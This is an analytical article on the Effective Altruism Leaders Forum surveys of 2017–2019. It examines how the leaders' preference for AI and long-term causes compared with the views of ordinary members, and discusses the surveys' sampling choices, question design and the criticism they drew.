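# The Effective Altruism Leaders Forum surveys and the gap between leaders and members on AI

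## The Leaders Forum, the open survey and what their questions measured

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then to do it. It grew between 2007 and 2012 out of charity research in New York, a giving pledge started by philosophers in Oxford, and online discussion boards about ethics and rationality. People in the movement call a broad problem to work on a "cause". EA became known for its work on global health and poverty, where a donor could pay for malaria nets and roughly estimate how many lives the money would save. Its work on animal welfare, mainly on factory farming, got less publicity. Both causes are called near-term because their benefits come soon. Other people in the movement prioritise threats that could end or permanently damage human civilisation, chiefly advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics.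 Most of them argue from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, since far more people may live in the future than are alive now. A final category, "meta work", covers building the EA community and researching which causes matter most.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), founded in Oxford in 2012, runs the movement's main conferences, supports local groups and maintains the EA Forum, an online discussion board. 80,000 Hours, founded in 2011 and for a long time part of the same legal body, gives career advice and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Open Philanthropy grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell to give away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became the movement's main funder. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours had both prioritised AI before anyone surveyed the leaders about causes.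 *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (Gleiberman, 2023) records that Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority area in 2016, and that 80,000 Hours has kept AI and other extinction risks at the top of its list of pressing problems since that year.

### The Leaders Forum

CEA held the first EA Leaders Forum, an invitation-only meeting, in 2016. It invited about 100 people, of whom 62 came, and the programme had no particular theme. From 2017 CEA narrowed the meeting to the movement's strategy, the health of its community and what might go wrong. It shortened the guest list to match, and by 2019 its staff were starting from 58 names. They looked mainly for people trying to shape the direction of the movement as a whole, and less for specialists in one cause. The director of a large malaria charity who took little interest in effective altruism as a movement was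 therefore not an obvious guest, even if many members donated to the charity.

According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Meta Coordination Forum*, CEA renamed the Leaders Forum the Coordination Forum in 2020 to emphasise coordination and decision-making rather than community leadership. It has been called the Meta Coordination Forum since 2022. The organisers wrote in *Meta Coordination Forum 2023* that about 40 people attended that year and that the group was not a collective decision-making body. The two descriptions are compatible if attendees make decisions for their own organisations afterwards, which is roughly what a coordination meeting is for. We can therefore infer little about the meeting's influence from the absence of a vote.

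The surveys began in August 2016, when 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations what kinds of people they needed and whether they were shorter of staff or of money (*What skills are effective altruist organisations short of*, 2017). A year later it ran a longer version, mostly at the Leaders Forum in Oakland, California, and also asked which causes made the best use of donations. It repeated the survey at the 2018 Forum. In 2019 CEA and 80,000 Hours compiled a new questionnaire on the movement's priorities and sent it to the people invited to that year's Forum.

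The sample reflects the survey's origin in hiring. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community* (2017) states that the survey aimed to include at least one person from every organisation that had full-time staff and whose founders strongly identified with the movement. 80,000 Hours emailed organisations that had nobody at the Forum. In a reply to a critic on the EA Forum that autumn, it gave a somewhat wider rule, which also admitted organisations that had helped to found the movement and organisations whose current leaders identified with it more than with any other community. Both rules excluded the Against Malaria Foundation. The sample also included a few unaffiliated researchers and two major donors. Here and below, "leaders" means the people who answered these surveys, including some who didn't run an organisation. Many people who ran charities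 popular with the movement never received the questionnaire.

### The EA Survey

The comparison group comes from the EA Survey, which Rethink Charity, an EA organisation, ran in these years. Researchers at its offshoot Rethink Priorities did much of the analysis. "Members" below means the people who answered the survey, which was open to anyone. McGeoch and Hurford (2017), who ran that year's edition, asked more than 300 individuals and groups to pass on the link. It went out through newsletters, Facebook groups, blogs, chat channels and emails to previous respondents, and the organisers encouraged everyone who saw it to share it further. The analysis included only respondents who said yes to the question "Could you, however loosely, be described as 'an Effective Altruist'?" The organisers instructed people to say yes if they broadly agreed with the movement's core ideas, even if they disliked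 the label.

This method reaches many people, but the mix of respondents depends heavily on who promotes the link. Whetstone and Hurford (2018), in *EA Survey 2018 Series*, counted 3,537 people, of whom 1,228 came from the official EA newsletter, 441 from the EA Forum, 223 from 80,000 Hours, 193 from a Facebook group for jokes about the movement and 143 from the blog Slate Star Codex.

McGeoch and Hurford made up an example to show how much this can matter. Suppose a blog has 500 readers in the movement, all men, and 400 of them take the survey, while a Facebook group has 1,000 members, all women, and only 100 take it. Men are then a third of the population but 80% of the sample. The same problem could also distort results about causes, because in their own data people who came through different channels differed in the causes they favoured. When how people enter a sample is related to what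 they believe, the result is selection bias, which a larger sample does not remove.

Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting the answers. If a census shows that women are half the population and too few women reply, they can give each woman's answer more weight. There is no census of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* classes the EA Survey as a non-probability sample that combines convenience sampling (taking whoever turns up) with snowball sampling (letting respondents recruit others), and accepts that the bias cannot be measured or corrected without an outside benchmark. Rethink Priorities instead checks how much a result changes when it splits respondents by the link they followed, how involved they are or how long they took to reply. A result that holds steady across all of these splits is more trustworthy, but the check cannot account for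 people who never saw the survey.

The EA Survey's response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are, but Rethink Priorities has estimated it for some groups. Its *EA Survey 2019* instalment on the size of the community compares 613 respondents who called themselves EA Forum members with about 1,522 active accounts, and 907 respondents who were local group members with an estimated 2,124 regular attendees. In a quick poll of staff at CEA and two sister organisations, 11 of 28 had taken the survey. All three rates are near 40%.

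The benchmark groups, however, are mostly people at levels 4 and 5 on the survey's five-point scale of self-reported engagement, which runs from having merely heard of the movement (1) to working for an EA organisation or helping to lead a group (5). The response rate among less engaged people is a guess. The community from level 3 up would number about 4,800 if the survey reached 30% of the people at level 3, and about 9,600 if it reached 10%. Under either assumption, the EA Survey over-represents committed people, so its "members" are more involved than the average sympathiser.

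A random sample needs a defined population and a known chance of selection for each person in it. The leader surveys lack these too, though this is less obvious because 80,000 Hours knew whom it had asked and could report that 38 of 44 people replied in 2017. That response rate is excellent, but 80,000 Hours staff drew up the list themselves, and a response rate can't show whether the list fairly represented the movement's leadership.

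### Three ways to ask about priorities

The organisers also asked the two groups different questions, so their answers would be hard to compare even if both samples were perfect.

In 2017 and 2018 the leaders answered a question, here called the extra-donation question, about EA Funds, which offered donors four funds, one each for the long-term future, the EA community, animal welfare and global development. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) describes the question. Respondents were to imagine a $1,000 donation to the community fund and then name, for each of the other three funds, the donation that would be equally valuable for the world. An answer of $2,000 for a fund means the respondent thinks a dollar there does half as much good as a dollar in the community fund, and an answer of $500 means twice as much.

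In 2019 the leaders were asked roughly what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each cause area over the next five years. "Resources" meant some fraction of Open Philanthropy's money, possible gifts from other large donors, and the skills and influence of the thousand or so most engaged people.

Members answered questions about their top cause. The EA Survey had long asked people to rate specific causes on a scale from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* (2019) added a forced choice between global poverty, animal welfare, meta work, the long-term future and "other". This was an improvement because the older list split the long-term future into several entries but kept poverty as one. If 40 out of 100 people put poverty first and 20 each chose AI, pandemics and nuclear war, poverty would be the most popular single cause even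 though 60 people favoured work on threats to humanity's future.

The division question and the top-cause question can produce very different figures from people with identical views. Suppose ten people each want 55% of resources to go to the long-term future, 25% to near-term causes and 20% to meta work. Their average answer to the division question would give the long-term future 55%, but 100% of them would name it as their single top cause. If one survey put the division question to five of them and another put the top-cause question to the other five, a careless reader would mistake the 45-point gap between the results for a difference in views.

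The top-cause question can also inflate a small disagreement. Suppose everyone in one group wants 45% for the long-term future and 35% for near-term causes, and everyone in another wants the reverse. The groups differ by only ten points on each, but everyone in the first would name the long-term future as the top cause and no one in the second would. The question can also hide a large disagreement. Someone who would give the long-term future 90% and someone who would give it 40%, with the rest spread thinly across other causes, would both choose it as their top cause.

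The extra-donation question differs from both because the answer depends on what other donors already fund. Suppose the movement spends $100 million a year, and the same ten people would like $55 million of it to go to the long-term future, $25 million to near-term causes and $20 million to meta work. One big funder has tilted the actual split to $65 million, $25 million and $10 million. Asked where the next $1,000 would do most good, all ten could sensibly say meta work, which has half of what they want for it, while still naming the long-term future as their top cause. If actual spending matched their ideal, they should rate an extra $1,000 as about equally valuable everywhere. If it would do more good in one area than another, moving some money there would improve the split, so the split would not have been ideal. The extra-donation question therefore mostly measures how underfunded a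 respondent thinks each area is. A high ratio for a fund is a reason to send it the next dollar, but it cannot be converted into the share of all resources that the respondent thinks the cause should have.

80,000 Hours warned in its 2017 report that the question concerns the value of marginal donations (the next dollar) rather than the average value of money across a cause. It also noted that Nick Beckstead managed both the long-term future fund and the community fund, and had less other money to draw on for his areas than the other two managers had for theirs. That alone could make a gift to his funds look better. Respondents may also have been rating the managers as much as the causes.

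Still, both reports by 80,000 Hours compared the leaders' fund ratios with the members' top causes and treated the contrast as a difference of opinion. The comparison has some basis, because a person who thinks a dollar for global development does a small fraction of the good of a dollar for the long-term future will probably not call poverty the top cause. The exception is someone who thinks poverty matters most but already gets plenty of money from governments and big foundations. So a large gap is still plausible, but the mismatch of questions is a good reason not to put a number on it.

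### The claim at issue

The dispute is about two claims. The first is that the leaders gave the long-term future, including AI, a much higher priority than the members did. The second, which depends on the first, is that the leaders were steering the movement towards their own view. According to Gleiberman, from about 2016 some members and even some leaders complained that CEA, 80,000 Hours and their partners were dictating priorities that ordinary members did not share. Gleiberman goes further and argues that CEA and the groups closest to it "set priorities and steer the movement" through the Leaders Forum, conferences, the online forum, the handbook and funding for local groups. Her evidence comes from documents and funding records, not the surveys. An opinion survey can provide direct evidence on the first claim but only indirect evidence on the second, because leaders and members would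 also differ if the people most convinced by longtermism were the most likely to take jobs in the movement, or if CEA had invited more of them to the Leaders Forum.

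## The 2017 and 2018 surveys: how leaders compared the four funds

### The August 2017 survey

In August 2017, 38 people answered 80,000 Hours' questionnaire. Five worked at Open Philanthropy, and three each worked at 80,000 Hours, CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on threats to humanity's survival. Thirteen other organisations had one or two respondents each, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, GiveWell, and Animal Charity Evaluators, GiveWell's counterpart for animal causes. The published list accounts for only 36 of the 38 people.

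On the extra-donation question, the median leader judged the long-term future fund and the community fund equally cost-effective, with each doing ten times as much good per dollar as the animal welfare fund and twenty times as much as the global development fund. 80,000 Hours also counted how many people ranked each fund first, splitting a person's vote if funds tied. The long-term future fund got 11.75 votes, the community fund 6.75, global development 2.75 and animal welfare 1.75. The votes total 23, so about 15 of the 38 respondents did not cast one.

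Leaders' estimates of the funds' relative cost-effectiveness spanned a factor of 3,000 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. 80,000 Hours expected that many answers were gut reactions, and noted that many people had written 1/x where they meant x on one of the harder questions. "Twenty times" is therefore best read as "much less good per dollar" rather than as a careful estimate.

80,000 Hours contrasted these answers with the 2017 EA Survey, in which 41% of about 1,450 members made poverty their top priority. In McCormick's write-up of that survey, 601 people put poverty first, about 19% chose cause prioritisation (research comparing causes), and 237 people, about 16%, chose AI. Another 150 chose threats to the far future other than AI. The two groups together make up about 26%, if nobody was counted twice, which is still well below the share for poverty.

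The contrast looks less stark if we also count cause prioritisation, which is a kind of meta work. About 45% of members favoured either the long-term future or cause prioritisation, against 41% for poverty alone. Among the leaders who voted, 80% favoured the long-term future or community fund. Because the questions differed, comparing 45% with 80% gives only a rough measure of the gap, but it is fairer than comparing members' 41% for poverty with the leaders' 2.75 votes.

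Neither the long-term future fund's name nor the question mentioned AI, so a leader could just as well have voted for it out of worry about engineered pandemics. Leaders probably did have AI in mind much of the time. The fund presumably concentrated on AI, since the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Discussion* of possible new funds, posted in mid-2017, lists as one option "a long-term future fund that focused on areas other than AI-Safety". Leaders had little to judge the fund by. According to *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability*, the long-term future and community funds had each reported only one grant by mid-December.

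The six respondents from CEA and 80,000 Hours also had a stake in how the community fund was judged. Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, disclosed that Beckstead, who managed both favoured funds, was a trustee of CEA. CEA had received a lot of money from an earlier fund that Beckstead ran, and might receive more from the new community fund. The six could still have answered in good faith, since people usually believe in the work they have chosen.

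### Reese's objection and Wiblin's reply

When 80,000 Hours announced the results on the EA Forum, Jacy Reese, who had taken the survey, objected in the comments that the makeup of the sample had determined the outcome. He sorted the 31 respondents who had an affiliation by their employer's cause and counted 14 in meta work, 12.5 on the far future, 3 on poverty and 1.5 on animals. The half counts come from his own employer, the Sentience Institute, which he split between animal welfare and the far future. Given those numbers, he wrote, it was unsurprising that meta and far-future work ranked highest.

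The count depends on some debatable labels. Reese put all five Open Philanthropy respondents under meta work, although Open Philanthropy staff managed all four funds, including those for animals and global development. Relabelling these respondents would still leave the poverty and animal groups far from parity.

Reese also disputed the rule for inclusion. He considered the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (which treats parasitic worms) and two animal groups, the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, as much a part of effective altruism as MIRI. The Good Food Institute's team often said they had founded it on the movement's principles. Reese argued that a rule favouring organisations founded after the movement formed will favour far-future work, because that field is newer. He added that the rule conveniently matched 80,000 Hours' own view of which causes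 matter.

More broadly, Reese worried about groupthink, because the movement encouraged people to adjust their opinions towards those of its leaders, and the leaders talked to one another. He said the survey had made him more worried that his own preference for the far future came from groupthink. In a later comment, he gave the example of two people who both prioritise the far future only because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation of how many people could live in it. A survey would record two opinions, although both rest on the same argument. He suggested asking leaders to rate the individual arguments instead.

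Robert Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' research director, replied that the results were informative about the groups surveyed, and that the article listed those groups near the start. He defended his rule as a natural way to group organisations and said it left out the Against Malaria Foundation, the animal charity Mercy for Animals and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. He thought the main problem was GiveWell, a central organisation with a huge budget. Its staff had supplied a single vote and no numbers, because they had no strong or clear view, so GiveWell had no influence on the medians. Specialists in one cause had also tended to skip the question, which Wiblin accepted could bias the answers.

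Wiblin put more weight on nine respondents who researched global priorities for a living, at organisations not committed to any one cause. They gave 5.75 votes to the long-term future fund, 2.75 to the community fund and 0.25 to each of the other two. He called this quite similar to the full sample, but that sample includes the nine researchers. By subtraction, the other 14 leaders gave 6 votes to the long-term future, 4 to the community, 2.5 to global development and 1.5 to animal welfare. The two favoured funds got 94% of the researchers' votes and 71% of the other leaders'. The researchers may see something the others miss because they spend their days comparing causes, or the job may attract people who already find longtermism convincing. If the job does attract such people, the researchers don't provide the independent check that Wiblin wanted.

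Wiblin partly agreed about groupthink. He thought the movement should be careful about everyone choosing the same causes, but that anyone surprised by the leaders' views had a reason to shift their own views towards them. He also promised to look for more answers from people doing direct work on poverty and animals.

### The June 2018 survey

In June 2018, 37 of the 55 people whom 80,000 Hours asked filled in the new survey, and 27 of them answered the fund question. The median leader now thought $600 to the long-term future fund did as much good as $1,000 to the community fund. They thought it would take $10,000 to the animal welfare fund or $20,000 to the global development fund to do the same amount of good.

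80,000 Hours published the spread of answers this time, with the community fund set at 100. The 10th and 90th percentiles were 16 and 283 for the long-term future fund, 3 and 107 for animal welfare, and 1 and 63 for global development. Roughly nine in ten leaders thought the global development fund was a worse use of an extra dollar than the community fund, while some rated animal welfare slightly above the community fund. Leaders also disagreed about the long-term future fund, and a few gave it less than a sixth of the community fund's value.

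In the 2018 survey, the long-term future fund got 18 first-place votes, the community fund 7, animal welfare 2 and global development 1, which makes 28 votes from 27 people. Percentages in an appendix fit a total of 27, with 18 votes for the long-term future fund, 6 for community, 2 for global development and 1 for animal welfare. Either way, the long-term future fund's share rose from about half in 2017 to about two-thirds. 80,000 Hours described the preference as slightly stronger than before. However, the two samples differed and fewer of the people asked replied in 2018, so individual leaders may not have changed their minds.

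The 2018 survey did mention AI in a question about which skills the movement as a whole would need more of over five years. Nineteen leaders picked expertise in machine learning or AI, and three picked expertise in the developing world. This is the survey's most direct evidence about AI, but the question was about shortages, and 80,000 Hours pointed out that a skill could score low because the movement already had plenty of people with it.

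### Why leaders and members might differ

In its 2018 report, 80,000 Hours offered three possible explanations for the gap between leaders and members.

The explanation most flattering to the leaders is that they were better informed. They had worked on these questions full-time, while many members had never encountered the arguments for longtermism in depth. Almost nobody outside the movement and its neighbouring communities starts out focused on future generations, and effective altruism's publicity had concentrated on poverty, so the movement had attracted people who already cared about poverty. Wiblin had reported in 2017 that most of the leaders, himself included, had first focused on global development or animal welfare and later changed their minds.

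The EA Survey offers some evidence that members drift towards the leaders' view over time. Hurford and Barnett's *Have EA priorities changed over time* reports that people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys had moved away from ranking poverty at or near the top, and that newcomers in 2017 were more favourable to poverty as a cause than veterans were. In 2015, though, newcomers had been less favourable to it than veterans, so the pattern isn't stable. The drift also doesn't show whether good arguments or social pressure caused it.

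80,000 Hours acknowledged that leaders might have come to longtermism for bad reasons. People who see themselves as intellectual leaders have an incentive to believe things that make their movement look cutting-edge. They may follow intellectual fashion, or prefer causes with elegant abstract arguments to causes they can make progress on. They may play down mainstream charity to set themselves apart from ordinary donors. Existing leaders may also hire people who share their idiosyncratic ideas.

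The remaining possibility was that the sample was biased, because the Forum's organisers might have invited more longtermists. All the checks 80,000 Hours ran in 2018 tested this explanation. A later defence of the surveys, *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020), accepts that the organisers had selected a group more sympathetic to longtermism than average.

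### The checks

80,000 Hours first reported what respondents themselves worked on: 10 on the long-term future, 8 on meta-research, 7 on movement building, 4 on animal welfare, 2 on poverty and 5 on something else. This confirms the imbalance that Reese had complained about. 80,000 Hours rightly answered that leaders naturally move into the areas they think most important, so the imbalance might result from their priorities rather than from who was invited. Either explanation would produce these numbers, so they can't show which is right.

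80,000 Hours then reviewed its rule for choosing organisations and judged it unbiased, while conceding that it left out every charity that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators recommended. 80,000 Hours had also included some community leaders who worked elsewhere. The 2018 sample had someone from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Wiblin had classed as outside the rule a year earlier, along with the Against Malaria Foundation and Mercy for Animals, but still no one from the other two. One extra respondent hardly changes a median, but this inclusion shows how much discretion 80,000 Hours had in choosing respondents.

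Next it recounted the answers with one vote per organisation, split among that organisation's respondents. The conclusions barely changed, so the result did not come from some organisations having more respondents than others, such as Open Philanthropy with four and GiveWell with one. The choice of organisations could still have produced it. Equal votes also give more weight to the eleven organisations with a single respondent, six of which worked on AI or other threats to humanity's survival.

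The most informative check was a new survey, for which 80,000 Hours contacted 20 people who worked at GiveWell, or at charities that GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators had recommended at some point. All of them had thought of themselves primarily as effective altruists before taking the job. 80,000 Hours explained that if these people preferred their own causes, that would only confirm that opinion was divided and that the results depended on who was asked. If even they rated long-term work as highly as their own, that would suggest broad agreement among the movement's professionals.

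Thirteen people replied, eight from animal groups and five from poverty groups. Eleven of them felt able to rate all four funds. The table gives the median ratings, with the community fund set at 100.

| Respondents | Community | Long-term future | Animal welfare | Global development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, 2017 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| Leaders, 2018 | 100 | 167 | 10 | 5 |
| Staff at poverty and animal groups, 2018 | 100 | 100 | 133 | 33 |
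| Both 2018 groups pooled | 100 | 100 | 23 | 10 |

Unlike the leaders, who had a low opinion of animal welfare work, these staff rated it above the long-term future. Global development still came last, mainly because the animal staff gave it 5 of their 6 votes for the worst fund. The five poverty staff were split. They gave 2 of their 5 first-place votes to global development and 3 to the community and long-term future funds, but they also gave the long-term future fund 2.5 of their 5 votes for the worst fund.

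80,000 Hours noted that the concessions went only one way. Nearly half of the staff's first-place votes went to the community or long-term future fund, while nobody in the main sample who worked on movement building or the long-term future thought direct work on poverty or animals was equally cost-effective. This is decent evidence that longtermism had support beyond the people paid to work on it, but it comes from eleven people, all chosen because they already identified with the movement. They were therefore more likely than most charity workers to have absorbed its arguments.

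Finally, 80,000 Hours added the eleven to the 27 leaders, which should make 38, although the published table lists 39. In the pooled sample, the long-term future fund lost its lead over the community fund, and the scores for animal welfare and global development roughly doubled, but the first two funds still ranked above the other two. 80,000 Hours took this as some evidence that its finding was robust. This was a weak test, since the original leaders still made up about 70% of the pool. The finding also holds, by a smaller margin, if the two groups count equally. The published vote shares would then give about 44% of first places to the long-term future fund, 24% to the community fund and 32% to the two near-term funds together.

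Biased invitations therefore probably exaggerated the leaders' preference without creating it. None of the checks shows whether the leaders were better informed or had talked each other into a mistake, and 80,000 Hours acknowledged that a view's popularity among leaders did not make it right.

### How 80,000 Hours used the answers

In 2017, 80,000 Hours told donors who broadly accepted the movement's outlook that the leaders' ratings should shift their views "quite a bit". It also used the leaders' answers in its career advice. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) describes how staff drew up their first explicit list of "priority paths", the careers they were most excited about and would coach people to enter. They based the list on the surveyed leaders' views, their own analysis of what was holding back work on the top problems, and where they could most easily help. The roles they newly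 emphasised included AI policy, AI strategy and pandemic prevention.

This advice affected people's careers. 80,000 Hours recorded 50 major career changes in 2017 that people attributed to it, up from 19 the year before, and AI safety research was its largest focus. But 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first on its list of problems, so it would very likely have sent people towards AI even if it hadn't surveyed the leaders.

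A separate poll at the 2017 Forum also cannot have prompted 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on people who were already involved, because the decision came months earlier. In the poll, 22 attendees said where they thought the movement was losing the most potential. They mostly pointed to the later stages, where involved people take up the best opportunities and then become more effective in them, rather than to reaching newcomers. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had reoriented its material over the past year towards these later stages because it agreed with this view. But according to its annual review, it had made that choice in its 2016 review, after noticing that small career changes had tripled while large ones had grown by only 73%.

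Leaders gave almost the same answer in 2018. 80,000 Hours also asked nine staff at poverty and animal groups, who put the bottleneck at an earlier stage, getting people interested and persuading them to take a first step, such as donating.

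## The 2019 survey and CEA's answers to its critics

### The dispute of August 2018

By the summer of 2018, members were also arguing about the material and events that CEA produced in the movement's name. Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, argued in *Problems with EA representativeness and how to solve it* (2018) that anything presented as effective altruism should reflect what a broad selection of members believed. He thought CEA's output favoured AI and the far future instead. One of his examples was the second edition of CEA's *Effective Altruism Handbook*, and he quoted a reader who had calculated that AI took up 45.7% of its pages on causes. The reader also cited Catherine Low's observation that the articles on animals and global poverty each spent more than half their length on reasons not to choose that cause.

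Savoie also added up the hours of talks at EA Global, CEA's main conference, in 2018. Amy Labenz, who chose the conference's content for CEA, replied with her own count. The table compares the two counts. The last column leaves out the 39% of talks that Labenz classed as meta work, government and policy, or "other".

| Cause | Savoie: hours | Savoie: share | Labenz: share of all talks | Labenz: share of talks on these three causes |
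|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and other extinction risks | 11.5 | 61% | 25% | 42% |
| Animal welfare | 4.5 | 24% | 21% | 35% |
| Global health and poverty | 3 | 16% | 14% | 23% |

Extinction risks got more time than animals and poverty combined by Savoie's count, but fewer talks than the two combined by Labenz's. Part of the difference comes from categories that Labenz used and Savoie left out. Savoie set meta talks aside, although he thought many were in effect about extinction risk. The rest must come from how they each labelled particular talks, or from Savoie counting hours while Labenz seems to have counted talks. Poverty came last of the three in both counts, in a year when more members named it as their top cause than any other.

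Savoie's more important argument was that if people who favour other causes keep dropping out, a survey of those who still attend will eventually show strong support for the favoured cause. He went to only every second EA Global, and many of the people he considered leaders in poverty work didn't go at all. He had the same worry about surveying leaders chosen by one organisation, because they would "generally hold that organization's cause as salient". He suggested surveying every organisation that more than half of members regard as part of the movement. That would take the choice away from CEA and 80,000 Hours, though it would favour organisations that members had already heard of.

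CEA replied on 14 August. *CEA on community building, representativeness, and the EA Summit* (Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe, 2018) argued that the movement should be "cause-impartial", meaning that people should choose causes by estimating how much good each would do, without favouring any from the start. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe thought CEA's own work should mostly be useful whichever cause turned out to matter most. Some of that work would be descriptive, reflecting what members were doing, as the EA newsletter did, and some would be prescriptive, taking a view on where the movement should go, as when CEA staff helped people into jobs the staff considered high-impact. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe wanted shared resources, such as the EA Forum, EA Funds and the conferences, to be mainly descriptive.

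CEA could be impartial in this sense and still promote AI heavily, if it compared causes fairly and concluded that AI matters most. Savoie objected that CEA presented its own conclusion as the movement's. Separating descriptive from prescriptive work would meet that objection if readers could tell which kind they were reading, but most people would expect a book called the *Effective Altruism Handbook* to be descriptive.

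Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe also admitted they didn't know whom CEA should represent. It might have to work on issues that experts thought unimportant if it represented everyone who identified with the movement, but it might neglect what most members cared about if it represented the consensus of leaders. They expected the answer to be a mixture of the two. Meanwhile, CEA had recruited about 25 advisers on conference content, was revising the handbook and was looking for new managers for the long-term future and community funds.

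In the comments on Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe's post, a commenter named Sam praised the policy but doubted that CEA followed it. Staff of the London group had worried that they would need to focus more on the far future to get CEA's money, and CEA said on its website that it preferred people who shared its longtermist outlook. One of the two replied that an impartial organisation could still hold views about causes, that "CEA should sometimes exercise leadership in the community", and that the division of resources between causes might be one area for it. This reply was tentative, but it is more direct evidence about steering than any of the surveys, because it comes from someone at CEA describing what CEA ought to do.

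The same author wrote that longtermism was emerging as an intellectual consensus in the movement. Another commenter, who did contract work for CEA, pointed out that more members had put poverty first in 2017 than had chosen AI and other far-future work combined. The author replied that they had meant something like "the influence-weighted opinion of EAs", and might be wrong even about that. Much of the disagreement over the surveys is about whether to weight opinions this way. Longtermism was clearly not the consensus in 2017 if everyone's opinion counts equally, but it may have been if opinions count in proportion to influence.

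### What the leaders answered in 2019

CEA and 80,000 Hours sent their new questionnaire to 56 people around the start of July 2019, and 33 answered. Aaron Gertler, who worked at CEA but neither took the survey nor chose the guests, published the results in November. *EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) lists six respondents from Open Philanthropy, four from the Future of Humanity Institute, three each from 80,000 Hours and CEA, and two each from the Effective Altruism Foundation and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Seven other organisations had one respondent each, among them MIRI, the AI company DeepMind, Animal Charity Evaluators and the Good Food Institute. Three more respondents worked for organisations so small that naming them would have identified the respondents, and the last three were large donors or advisers. The list includes neither GiveWell nor any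 charity that works mainly on global poverty.

On average, the leaders said that 54.3% of the movement's resources over the next five years should go to the long-term future, 23.5% to near-term causes and 20.3% to meta work. The small remainder went to areas they suggested themselves. Almost all of them gave something to each of the three main categories.

This was also the first published survey to show what share leaders would give to AI. The questionnaire split AI into two options, one for advanced systems arriving sooner and one for them arriving later. Commenters who had read the full table put the sooner option at 18% and AI as a whole at about 30%, which leaves about 12% for the later option. On those figures, AI would get more than half of the long-term share and more than all the near-term causes together.

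Splitting AI this way also hid how far ahead it was. Gertler observed that every option averaged less than 20%, and concluded that 20% had been too high a threshold for another question, about undiscovered causes. AI would have averaged well over 20% as a single option.

The leaders were asking for a large change. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that AI received about $40 million of the $416 million the movement spent in 2019, or 10%, and 18% of the work done by its most engaged members. To combine money and labour, 80,000 Hours guessed that a year of someone's work is worth $100,000, which gave AI a 13% share. It warned that this value could be off by a factor of ten, but any value would put AI's combined share between 10% and 18%, well short of the leaders' 30%. The choice of value matters much more for global health, which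 received 44% of the money but only 6% of the labour.

The wording of the question may have lowered the share for poverty. Its definition of resources covered money from Open Philanthropy and other large donors but didn't mention small donors. According to 80,000 Hours, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $80 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2019, and GiveWell brings in many donors who won't fund anything else. Because the definition left out much of this money, a leader could reasonably have given poverty a smaller share than if the question had covered everything the movement gives.

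Other survey answers show that the leaders weren't very sure of their priorities. Twenty-five people estimated the probability that some cause deserved more than 20% of the movement's resources but was getting little attention. Half put it at 36.5% or higher, and a quarter put it at 70% or higher.

Some leaders made the same criticisms as the critics. One gave "Groupthink" as the movement's most pressing problem. Another complained of a centralised community, and of a disproportionate focus on AI that led to too much funding there and frustrated people who had trouble contributing. One respondent thought the movement might regret "overfunding or focusing too closely on AI work" in five years, and another feared a large bet on AI that would come to nothing. The answers are anonymous, so a few people may have written all of them. The average leader wanted AI to have a larger share than it was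 getting, which suggests that only a minority thought it was already overfunded.

### The argument over the guest list

Readers of the results immediately asked who had attended. One commenter named nine organisations, including GiveWell, Rethink Priorities, Charity Entrepreneurship and Founders Pledge, and asked whether CEA had invited them. Someone from the discussion site LessWrong said nobody there had been invited, although CEA had invited them the year before. Someone from Rethink Charity said the same of that organisation and its projects. These included Rethink Priorities, whose researchers analysed the EA Survey, so the people who knew most about members' opinions hadn't been invited.

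Gertler declined to go through the nine names. He said some organisations didn't want a public link to the movement because much of their work happened outside it, and that answering for the others would reveal which ones they were. The commenter didn't think this justified giving up so much transparency, and doubted that it was the real reason. Gertler replied that he had planned to say yes or no for every name until one of the organisations asked him not to. He disclosed that several of the nine had staff, board members or advisers among the invitees, and acknowledged that the event "did skew longtermist". A MIRI employee defended him, arguing that CEA should be able to publish interesting findings without disclosing everything about a meeting.

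A commenter named Michael found it strange that the list of respondents included DeepMind and the Good Food Institute but not the Against Malaria Foundation, the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly or the Humane League. He argued that any rule for inclusion would draw arbitrary lines between causes, so an average across all of them meant little. Gertler mostly agreed and said he wouldn't give much weight to the figures on causes. He thought they were still useful for ruling out extremes, such as the idea that most leaders would give nothing to wild animal welfare. CEA wanted guests who tried to shape the movement as a whole, and some guests from single-cause organisations had experience of building the movement or working on other causes.

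The most detailed objection came from someone who thought Gertler should have listed this rule among the survey's weaknesses in the report. This critic wrote that the list looked odd if CEA wanted people who built the movement. It mostly contained organisations focused on the long-term future, especially AI, and about half of the respondents were in London (a figure that must include Oxford) and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area. It lacked groups that prioritised poverty and, to a lesser extent, animal groups. The critic named seven organisations that they thought belonged on the list and, recalling Reese's objection to the 2017 survey, warned that readers would take the 30% for AI as more broadly representative than it was.

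Gertler pointed out in reply that people from some of the seven had been invited but didn't attend or didn't answer. After another commenter called this highly misleading, he said it was true of three of the seven, and the commenter apologised. If Rethink Charity's account was right, the three didn't include Rethink Priorities or its sister project for local groups, both of which were among the seven.

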